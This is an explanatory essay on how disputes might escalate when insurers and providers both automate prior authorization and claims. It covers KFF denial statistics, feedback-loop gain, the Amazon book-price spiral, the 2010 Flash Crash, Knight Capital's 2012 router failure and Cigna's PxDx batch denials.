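# Escalation when both sides of an administrative dispute are automated

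## How insurance disputes work and what it means for them to escalate

In American health care, a provider (a hospital, doctor or medical group) treats the patient and sends the bill to an insurer, which decides whether to pay and how much. The two often disagree. The insurer may doubt that the patient needs the treatment, find that a document is missing, or think the provider billed under too expensive a code. Staff on both sides still argue many of these points by form, fax and telephone, but both sides now use AI for parts of the work. Insurers use it to review treatment requests and claims, and providers use it to write requests, code bills and draft appeals.

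Escalation here means that a dispute grows in volume, cost or severity because each side responds to the other. If software makes it cheaper to deny a request, insurers might deny more, providers might file more appeals, and insurers might then buy more software to handle them. How far this could go in health insurance is an open question. A version of it happened earlier in financial markets, where programs have traded against one another for decades and regulators have documented several of the failures in detail.

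### One treatment, from request to payment

*Administrative AI* (2026) describes a workshop that the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) held with insurers, health systems, technology firms and federal agencies. It gives the example of a doctor who requests 18 sessions of physical therapy when the standard of care supports 12.

Before the first session, staff at the practice check whether the patient's coverage is active and whether the plan requires prior authorization, the insurer's approval in advance. According to PHTI, four major insurers between them require prior authorization for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but all four require it for only 3% of those codes. If the patient's plan requires it, the practice sends a request with the supporting medical records. CAQH (2025), an industry organization that surveys insurers and providers about their paperwork every year, found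 that 40% of prior authorizations are fully electronic, compared with 98% of claim submissions. The remaining prior authorizations involve web portals, phones or fax machines.

At the insurer, software or a clerk checks the request against the plan's criteria. A request that clearly meets them can be approved without a doctor's review. Other requests go to a clinician, because the law requires many plans to have a medical professional review every denial. The physical therapy patient will probably get a partial denial, with 12 sessions approved and six refused. Federal rules give Medicare Advantage and several other kinds of plan seven days to answer an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one.

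PHTI estimates that each submission cycle costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30. A request with a missing document or a mismatched name costs more than a clean one, a request involving a real clinical disagreement costs more still, and a request with both problems costs the most. Often neither side can tell which kind of request it has until the review is under way.

The doctor can accept the 12 sessions, send more records, or ask for a peer-to-peer review, which is a conversation with a physician who works for the insurer. The doctor can also file a formal appeal, which asks the insurer to reconsider. If a Medicare Advantage plan denied the care as medically unnecessary, a physician who had no part in the denial must decide the appeal, normally within 30 days. An appeal probably costs the provider more than a first request because someone, often a doctor, has to answer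 the insurer's stated reasons.

If the insurer upholds its own denial, the case can go to outside review. A Medicare Advantage plan has to forward the case to an independent reviewer under contract to the federal government. The patient can then appeal to an administrative law judge and eventually, if enough money is at stake, to a federal court. With most private insurance, the patient has to ask for the outside review. The insurer pays for it, apart from a small filing fee in some states, and the reviewer's decision binds the insurer.

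Once the patient has had the sessions, a second process starts. The provider translates its notes into diagnosis and procedure codes and submits a claim. The insurer checks the claim against the policy, the contract and the codes, and then pays it, reduces it or refuses it. An earlier approval mostly settles whether the patient needed the treatment, so the insurer can still dispute the code, the documentation or the price. A refused claim has its own appeals process. If the provider has no contract with the insurer, some price disputes go to federal arbitration, where an arbiter picks one of the two sides' offers.

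### How often insurers deny, and how often anyone objects

The best numbers come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover about 33 million people in Medicare, because the federal government requires those insurers to report them. The totals are from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF. The last two counts in the table are calculated from KFF's percentages.

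| Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 52.8 million | |
| Denials, full or partial | 4.1 million | 7.7% of decisions |
| Appeals to the insurer | about 470,000 | 11.5% of denials |
| Appeals that succeeded, fully or partly | about 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |

(The 82% success rate that often appears in this debate is the figure for 2023.)

About 3.6 million denials drew no appeal. Part of the reason is that patients struggle to understand insurers' letters, as *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) points out. Another is presumably the effort of appealing, which AI reduces.

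The success rate probably overstates the share of denials that were wrong. Providers choose which denials to appeal and will tend to pick the ones they expect to win, so the 3.6 million they did not appeal probably include a larger share of sound denials. KFF also notes that a successful appeal may only mean that the first request lacked the right documents. Among large Medicare Advantage insurers, the rate ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. In traditional Medicare, the government-run program, only 28.7% of appeals succeeded in 2022, the latest year with comparable data, though that program requires prior authorization for very few services. Still, when four appeals in five succeed, a provider that can write them with little effort has a strong reason to write more.

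PHTI puts the cost at $60 to $80 a cycle for both sides together, so 52.8 million requests would cost roughly $3 billion to $4 billion a year. This estimate is crude, since an electronic request approved without dispute must cost far less than a contested one. PHTI also cites estimates that prior authorization cuts medical and drug spending by as much as 5%, which benefits whoever pays for the care.

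### How much of this runs on AI

State insurance regulators made the fullest count of health insurers using AI. Sixteen states sent a survey to large health insurers on October 31, 2024, and 93 companies answered. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, reports that 78 of them (84%) were using AI or machine learning somewhere in their health insurance business. That figure is weaker than it looks because the survey's definition included generalized linear models, a statistical method much older than the current wave of AI, and an insurer counted as a user even if it had only a marketing tool.

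Of the 76 companies that sell individual policies, 52 said they were using, planning or exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests, and 29 of those had it in production. Nine were at least exploring AI to deny requests, and four had it in production. By their own account, insurers mostly wanted software that approves requests quickly and passes the rest to a person.

Other published percentages from the same survey differ. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Michael Humphreys, 2025), the regulators' summary, put AI in production for prior authorization at 29%. Mello and colleagues give 37% as the share of insurers using it. Both figures seem to start from the same 18 companies. Humphreys's 29% is 18 of the 62 companies that had any use or plans in that area. The 37% matches the survey's table only if one adds the 16 companies that expected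 to start within a year and divides by all 93. Without those 16, the share is 19%. The count of 18 is also hard to reconcile with the 29 companies that reported approval tools in production for individual policies alone. Perhaps respondents read the broader question more narrowly. The survey can't support an estimate much more precise than between a fifth and two fifths of insurers in late 2024.

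The survey also asked what share of each company's AI acts with no human involved. Of 84 companies, 54 answered zero and 21 answered 5%. The requesting states had agreed not to use the answers to judge compliance, which gave companies less reason to misreport. But Mello and colleagues worry that when an AI tool assembles the evidence and writes the summary, the human reviewer starts with a preconceived idea of the right answer. A company could truthfully answer zero even if software heavily influences most of its denials.

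These answers are two years old and cover only insurers. CAQH's 2025 survey found that more than half of plans and a quarter of providers were using some kind of AI. By PHTI's workshop in January 2026, both sides were investing heavily in AI, and several participants reported "bot wars", automated back-and-forth over a single request.

### Three things that can grow

The word "escalation" covers at least three developments in this debate, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

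Disputes can escalate by involving more exchanges per case. Six physical therapy sessions that once led to a request and a denial might lead to a request, a query, a resubmission, a denial and two appeals. Medicare Advantage has seen a mild increase of this sort, with providers and patients appealing 7.5% of denials in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024.

The number of requests can also rise without escalation when more people enroll. Prior authorization requests in Medicare Advantage have risen every year since 2021, but membership also grew, from 22 million in 2019 to 33 million in 2024. The number of requests per member was 1.7 in both years, so the increase came from enrollment and not from either side responding to the other.

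Escalation can also mean higher spending, but the cost of the paperwork needs to be separated from the cost of the care. The amount of paperwork can grow while its total cost falls. In CAQH's index, medical transactions between insurers and providers rose 10% in the latest year, from 62.3 billion to 68.8 billion, while spending on them fell 9%, from $83.0 billion to $75.3 billion. The cost per transaction fell from $1.33 to about $1.09. The year was unusual because the industry was recovering from the ransomware attack on the payment processor Change Healthcare. The index also doesn't track appeals as a category. Even so, these figures are a reason not to treat message counts as a measure of waste.

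Spending on care can rise while the number of disputes falls, so someone who tracked only disputes would think the conflict was easing. If AI writes better requests and insurers approve more of them, there will be fewer denials and appeals but a larger bill for treatment. Tools that document visits more fully can have a similar effect by supporting more expensive billing codes, which the insurer pays without disputing them.

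### Loop gain, and a book about flies

Some back-and-forth dies out by itself, and some grows until an outsider steps in. Engineers tell the two apart by the gain of the feedback loop, in which each action changes the conditions that prompt the next. The loop gain is the size of a disturbance after one trip round the loop, divided by its size before. With a gain of 0.5, the disturbance halves on every trip and soon vanishes, while with a gain of 1.2 it grows by a fifth on every trip for as long as the loop keeps running.

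A good example comes from online bookselling. In the spring of 2011, a researcher in a Berkeley biology lab looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a standard work from 1992 that had gone out of print. There were 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91. Michael Eisen, the head of the lab, reloaded the page over the following days and worked out what the two sellers' pricing programs were doing, as he describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

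Once a day the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. If *b* is bordeebook's price before a round, then after it

*b*(next) = 1.270589 × 0.9983 × *b* ≈ 1.268 × *b*

The loop gain was therefore about 1.27, so both prices rose by about 27% a round. At the end of Eisen's second day of watching, bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at that gain would give $23.7 million, which closely matches the actual peak of $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day profnath dropped its price to $106.23, presumably because a person had looked, and bordeebook's program followed it down to $134.97. From there, the same two rules would take about 51 rounds, or seven weeks, to get back to $23 million.

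Each rule made some sense on its own. Profnath wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small amount. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and meant to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Neither program had an upper limit on price. But the gain came from multiplying the two rules together, so it can't be worked out from either one alone. If profnath had undercut by 22% instead of 0.17%, the gain would have been 0.99 and prices would have drifted slowly down, even with bordeebook's rule unchanged. An insurer or a hospital that tests only its own software can't work out the combined gain either.

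The loop was also slow, taking about a day per trip, yet the price still reached eight figures. Whether a loop escalates depends on its gain, while its speed determines how long people have to notice and step in. So the slow pace of insurance disputes, with their seven-day and 30-day deadlines, doesn't rule out escalation.

KFF's figures allow a rough version of this calculation for appeals. Every 100 denials lead to 11.5 appeals, and insurers fully uphold the denial in 19.3% of those, leaving about 2.2 denials upheld after one round. The gain is therefore 0.022, and disputes end almost at once. If AI made appeals so cheap that every denial drew one, and the success rate held, the gain would be 0.19. The success rate would probably fall because providers would be appealing weaker cases, but even if insurers upheld half of all denials, the gain would be only 0.5. The gain can't exceed 1 as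 long as each denial permits one appeal and each appeal gets one answer, and the law also limits the number of appeal levels. Informal exchanges are more prone to escalation because one query can set off several replies and nothing caps the number of rounds.

A gain below 1 does not rule out an unmanageable number of appeals. If every Medicare Advantage denial in 2024 had led to an appeal, insurers would have had 4.1 million appeals to decide instead of about 470,000, nearly nine times as many. That increase would overwhelm a department, even though it would not be runaway growth in the engineering sense.

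The loop with more room to grow is slower and runs from one case to the next. When appeals increase, an insurer changes its criteria, and providers respond by changing how they document every patient, including those whose care was not in dispute. KFF's data can't show how strongly each side's changes drive the other's, because they record outcomes but not why either side changed its practices.

### Some terms from trading

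A stock exchange matches orders, which are instructions to buy or sell a given number of shares. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept, while a market order is filled at whatever price is available. Unmatched limit orders stay in the order book, the exchange's running list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices.

Suppose a company's order book holds offers to sell 100 shares at $10.00, 100 at $10.10 and 100 at $12.00. A market order to buy 300 shares takes all three offers, and the last trade happens at $12.00. The price has jumped by a fifth although nobody has learned anything about the company. If thousands of shares had been on offer at $10.00, the price would not have moved. Traders call a book with few orders thin, and a single large order can move the price a long way in a thin book.

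Many of the orders in the book come from market makers, firms that post a price at which they will buy and a slightly higher one at which they will sell, and profit from the difference. Many of them are also high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second and hold what they buy only briefly. Posting and cancelling orders costs them very little. When their programs detect something they can't price, they can pull every order from the book before a person could read a number on the screen.

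## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, dropped by nearly 1,000 points, and no news that afternoon explained the drop. Like the two pricing programs on Amazon, the trading programs seem to have each done what their owners set them to do, but caused the crash by interacting.

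Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash and published a joint report that autumn. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carried an edited version of the report's summary.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index, or about $55,000 that day. Investors use it to bet on the American stock market as a whole or to protect themselves against a fall. It trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic platform. A close substitute, the fund SPY, holds the shares in the S&P 500 and trades on stock exchanges. Arbitrageurs profit from gaps between the two prices by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, which normally keeps the prices together.

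### From the sell order to the last buyers

Worries about Greek government debt had already helped push the Dow down about 2.5% by 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, and buy orders waiting in the E-mini's order book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The joint report didn't name the firm, but *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies it as Waddell & Reed. The firm used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and the whole sale took about 20 minutes. When the firm had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, it mixed manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

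At first high-frequency traders, long-term investors and arbitrageurs bought what the program sold. The high-frequency traders built up about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually hold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to cut that position, competing with the program for buyers. In the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, about a third of the market's volume. The program sold faster because volume had risen. The E-mini fell about 3% in the four minutes to the end of 2:44.

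Then buyers became scarce. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but increased their holdings by only about 200. The joint report compares this to passing a hot potato. These trades made up about 49% of all trading in those seconds, so nearly half of the volume that set the program's pace came from firms whose net buying was close to zero. The price fell another 1.7% in those 15 seconds. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, worth about $58 million, or less than 1% of the morning's level.

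### A toy version of the loop

A simple calculation shows why a rule based on volume can be dangerous. It is an illustration, not a reconstruction of the day. Let *V*₀ be the number of contracts a minute that would trade without the program, and *S* the number the program sells. Suppose other traders resell each of those contracts *m* times. Total volume is then *V*₀ + (1 + *m*)*S*, and the program sells 9% of it:

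*S* = 0.09 × [*V*₀ + (1 + *m*)*S*]

Solving for *S* gives

*S* = 0.09 *V*₀ / (1 − 0.09(1 + *m*))

The term 0.09(1 + *m*) is the loop gain. Each extra contract the program sells adds 1 + *m* contracts to volume, so the program sells an extra 9% of that number in the next minute.

| Resales per contract (*m*) | Loop gain | Program's steady selling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.099 *V*₀ |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.196 *V*₀ |
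| 10 | 0.99 | 9 *V*₀ |
| 11 | 1.08 | no finite limit |

Five resales per contract double the program's selling rate. The gain reaches 1 at *m* ≈ 10.1, and above that the rate has no steady level. Growth is slowed because the program based its rate on the whole previous minute. Starting from zero with *m* = 11, the program would be selling at about 1.9 times *V*₀ after 13 minutes.

The real loop probably didn't run away by itself. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. If it kept to its 9%, about 390,000 contracts traded in those 13 minutes, or 30,000 a minute. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), a different paper with the same title, puts the average for the three previous days at 98.67 contracts a second, or about 5,900 a minute. If all the volume above that average was resales of the program's contracts, *m* was about 8 and the gain about 0.8. Both figures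 are upper limits, because trading was already heavy before 2:32 and other investors were selling too. The loop may therefore have multiplied the program's selling rate by up to five. The collapse in price also required an order book with hardly any buyers.

### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The pause was triggered by Stop Logic, a safeguard against cascades of stop orders. A stop order turns into an order to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, and that sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next stop order. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the exchange pauses the E-mini when such a cascade would carry the price more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. It then reopened trading with an auction, as it does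 at the start of each trading day.

Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to climb, even though the program was selling faster than before. It sold its remaining 40,000 contracts by about 2:51, at roughly 7,300 a minute compared with 2,700 a minute before the pause. The pause hadn't turned off the program or its rule, so the obvious explanation for the recovery is that buyers came back.

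It is less certain whether the pause brought traders back. According to the joint report, it relieved some of the selling pressure and attracted buyers. Aldrich and colleagues point out that E-mini and SPY prices stayed out of line for minutes afterwards, with a gap that reached five index points or more. They also found that reports of SPY trades had been increasingly delayed since about the start of the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause, the data feed began to label those trades as late, and the recovery followed. Traders may have withdrawn because they distrusted the prices on their screens, then returned once the labels showed that the trades had been reported late. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the regulators' staffs did not think data delays were the main cause.

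While the E-mini recovered, many individual stocks kept falling. Trading firms had built their own pauses into their systems, and the sudden drop triggered many of them at about the same time. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would cancel trades afterwards, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms resumed trading at less generous prices. Others switched to manual trading and could cover only a few stocks, and a significant number left the market.

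Their absence exposed stub quotes, which market makers post far from the current price only to meet a formal duty to quote. For some stocks, a stub quote was now the only price a market order could get. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and back to $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their earlier prices, and the exchanges later cancelled them. However, more than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

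### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had unusually good data for judging the fast traders' role in this. They used a record of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, which identified the account on each side and covered more than 15,000 accounts. All four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the joint report drew on an early version of their analysis, so the two analyses are not independent.

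They first used data from the three days before the crash to pick out accounts that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts, so an account's trading on 6 May did not affect its classification. An account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of those three days. On average over those days, its net position at the close could not exceed 5% of its daily volume, and its typical swing in net position during the day could not exceed 0.5% of that volume. They labelled the 16 busiest of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 190 on a normal day, Market Makers.

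The 16 accounts handled 34% of volume on the earlier days and 29% on the day of the crash. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. From 2:32 to 2:45, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The two groups of intermediaries together could have absorbed perhaps a fifth of that.

The study then compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in price. Normally the High Frequency Traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, and the Market Makers did the opposite. During the crash the Market Makers' pattern shifted, but the High Frequency Traders' pattern showed no significant change while prices fell. However, the fall supplied only about 800 seconds of data, and a test on so few can miss a real change.

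If the pattern stayed the same, these traders' ordinary habits were enough to do harm. On the earlier days, they accounted for 34% of the selling that hit waiting buy orders, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before the best buying price dropped. They were good at selling just before a fall, and they did much the same on 6 May. When the order book is full, this selling costs slower traders a tick at a time, or $12.50 a contract, but when the book is nearly empty, it presumably helps to remove the few remaining buy orders.

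On this evidence, the high-frequency traders did not start the crash but probably added to it. The study notes that their sale of about 2,000 contracts coincided with further price falls, but it does not say that one caused the other.

### Other explanations

On the day the joint report came out, the CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Waddell & Reed did not consider itself a culprit, and said in a statement in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* that its 75,000 contracts were about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day and that the market normally absorbs such sales easily. But the sale took 20 minutes, so a full day's volume is the wrong comparison. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, roughly two fifths of the net selling by all long-term sellers since 2:32.

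The market data firm Nanex argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would make it much less disruptive. Kirilenko and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had the seller's own trading records and found that half of its orders were market orders.

The financial economists David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara emphasize one-sided orders. When nearly everyone is selling, a market maker keeps buying contracts that then lose value, until it stops buying. Their measure of this danger, VPIN, divides trading into blocks of equal volume and estimates the imbalance between buying and selling in each block. According to the magazine strategy+business, they calculated afterwards that VPIN had been near record levels an hour before the crash. López de Prado, who then worked for the investment firm Tudor, told a journalist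 it could have given two hours' warning.

Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, tested the measure and found that it predicted short-term volatility poorly and peaked after the crash. They also found that most of its apparent predictive power came from a mechanical link with trading intensity. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash: A rejoinder*, answered that their critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate". VPIN's value as an alarm therefore remains in doubt, but the gap of 30,000 contracts between long-term sellers and buyers shows that orders were lopsided. It is harder to say how much of the imbalance caused the crash and how much was investors reacting to it.

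In *The flash crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) examine the link between markets. Arbitrageurs normally buy E-minis when they get cheap and sell SPY or the underlying shares, which spreads the selling over a much larger pool of buyers. If they stop, a large seller of E-minis has only the buyers in that one order book. According to Aldrich and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen put the break in this link at about 2:44:27 and its return at about 2:53:33. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". The timing fits the final plunge well, but the link broke more than three minutes after the steep fall began, so the break can't explain how the fall started.

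It is also unclear why arbitrageurs would turn down an easy profit. Aldrich and colleagues found that SPY orders on Nasdaq kept responding to E-mini prices within seven or eight milliseconds until the pause, so the data connection was working. They suspect that the arbitrageurs had reached their risk limits. In a market that only falls, a firm that keeps buying futures and selling shares builds up large positions on both exchanges and can't unwind them.

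In 2015 the American government named another suspect in the crash, Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. It accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. According to the complaint, he typically placed orders to sell 2,400 contracts, split equally among four prices some way above the market, which made selling pressure look greater than it was. Sarao later pleaded guilty, but his plea did not establish whether the spoofing caused the crash.

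Aldrich and colleagues tested the causal claim on 34 trading days from 2010 and 2011, measuring how the balance of buy and sell orders at each level of the order book related to the price change over the next five seconds. An extra 2,400 sell contracts at the levels Sarao used was associated with a price fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent), whereas the E-mini fell about 500 basis points during the crash. The effect was statistically significant only when the sample included the day of the crash. Similar imbalances had appeared on several days in late April and early May without a crash.

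Aldrich and colleagues conclude that Sarao's orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash, and the size of the gap makes that persuasive. But an average over mostly ordinary days may understate the effect of such orders when the order book is nearly empty. They also concede that nobody can now rule out that some programs were looking for imbalances deep in the book and left the market because of them.

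### What the loop depended on

The selling program and the high-frequency traders were connected only through the market's public data. The traders generated volume when they sold contracts, and the program used that volume to set its pace. In the stock market, falling prices similarly led many firms to pause trading at once, though each did so separately. According to the joint report, one firm's withdrawal may hardly matter, but many simultaneous withdrawals can produce a crisis.

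The program's rule also used volume as a sign of plentiful buyers. That may be reasonable on a quiet day, but it failed on 6 May because a contract passed between two high-frequency traders counted as much as one sold to a pension fund that meant to keep it. A limit on either price or pace would have weakened the link between volume and the program's selling. The firm's earlier sale of 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, averaging under 250 a minute, less than a tenth of the program's rate before the pause.

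The last stage was a 15-second plunge, too fast for anyone to notice it, understand it and telephone the right trading desk. Only an automatic pause came in time. But someone at the firm could have stopped the program during the nine minutes between the start of the sale and the start of the steep fall, or during the more than five minutes it ran after the pause.

Regulators responded by adding automatic trading pauses. The existing market-wide pauses had not triggered on 6 May, and in June the SEC approved a trial of pauses for individual stocks in the S&P 500. If a stock's price changed by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for the next five. These pauses were an early form of the halts that markets relied on in 2015 and 2020.

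## Knight Capital in 2012 and mass errors in automated claims decisions

The trading pauses that regulators added after the Flash Crash respond to sudden price moves, so they do little about a firm that is sending orders by mistake if prices don't jump. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. No rival program provoked the orders. Two disputed episodes in benefit decisions, at the insurer Cigna and at Michigan's unemployment agency, also involved software on only one side. None of the three is an example of escalation, but they show how long a mass error can run before anyone stops it. Software on the other side could change that time.

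### How Knight's router lost count

The SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, describes the sequence of events. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges and other trading venues. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, by 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the router from sending more child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg had no way to stop sending orders, but this did no harm as long as nothing activated it.

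In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its new code, meant to replace Power Peg, reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

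On the morning of 1 August, Power Peg began processing customers' orders and kept sending child orders for each one, however many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 per order. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and had sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume.

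Knight's router did its damage because it no longer responded to anything, including its own completed trades, whereas the selling program in the Flash Crash sped up in response to volume that other programs generated.

### Warnings and a failed repair

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system began sending Knight staff emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

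When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to the software that sent orders. Knight's unwanted positions eventually totalled more than 3,000 times that limit. The monitoring tool didn't display limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when volume was high. Because the account also held trades from other sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

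Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router kept running. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, presumably because it was the most recent change. But those servers still held the Power Peg code, so the same flag now activated it there too, and the problem got worse. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

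An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure would have stopped the orders without anyone having to diagnose the fault. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, so at that pace they would have reached a $150 million limit in about a minute. If the loss had grown in proportion to the positions, it would have been around $10 million.

### What the market access rule requires

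The SEC had already adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an erroneous price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must describe its controls in writing and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

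Knight had controls against erroneous orders in several systems, but they checked orders before they reached the router. The 212 parent orders were genuine, and the error arose when the router multiplied them. The SEC therefore faulted Knight for lacking adequate controls immediately before orders left for the market, such as a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. With 212 orders going in and millions coming out, even a crude comparison would have caught the fault.

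The order doesn't explicitly require such a control to be separate from the trading program, but the accident is a strong argument for separating them. Power Peg's stopping rule was part of the router's code, and an edit to that code disabled it without anyone noticing for seven years. A separate program that adds up outgoing orders and blocks them at a fixed total doesn't depend on the trading code being right. It also has to block orders before they leave. Knight's monitoring tool was separate from the router, but it could only show trades that had already happened.

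Knight's compliance reviews had missed this gap because they largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. In 2013 it agreed to pay $12 million over the August accident. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

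### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. According to the records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 of them.

Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". After a patient has a test or treatment, software compares the procedure code on the bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers that procedure necessary. If the codes match, Cigna pays. Otherwise the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial. Former Cigna doctors said they signed in batches without opening patients' files.

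PxDx made small bills worth denying. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying the claim was often cheaper. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to deny 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and to save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. In another document, the company estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

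In a statement that July, Cigna (2023) said that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and that its denials are less than 1% of all Cigna claims. According to Cigna's fact sheet, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, the company automatically pays 94% of the claims PxDx reviews. Providers can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code or appeal, and Cigna says the savings go to its clients, such as employers.

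This is compatible with ProPublica's numbers. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims reviewed, the software handled about 5 million claims in those two months and approved 4.7 million. Cigna also claims that PxDx is not an algorithm, which is hard to accept because a fixed rule for comparing codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. Its claim that the process doesn't use AI is more plausible.

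Nobody outside Cigna seems to know how many of the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that it cheaply identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. But Cigna also used it to deny payment for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor whose own physician suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although finding one would have required a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. One case can't establish an error rate. ProPublica reported that a U.S. House committee later asked Cigna how often patients appealed PxDx denials and won. So few patients appealed that even that figure would leave most denials unexamined.

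Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The federal district court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed all six named plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits. It allowed three of them to pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duties to members of employer health plans, and two of those three to also pursue a claim under California's unfair competition law. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but did not give another.

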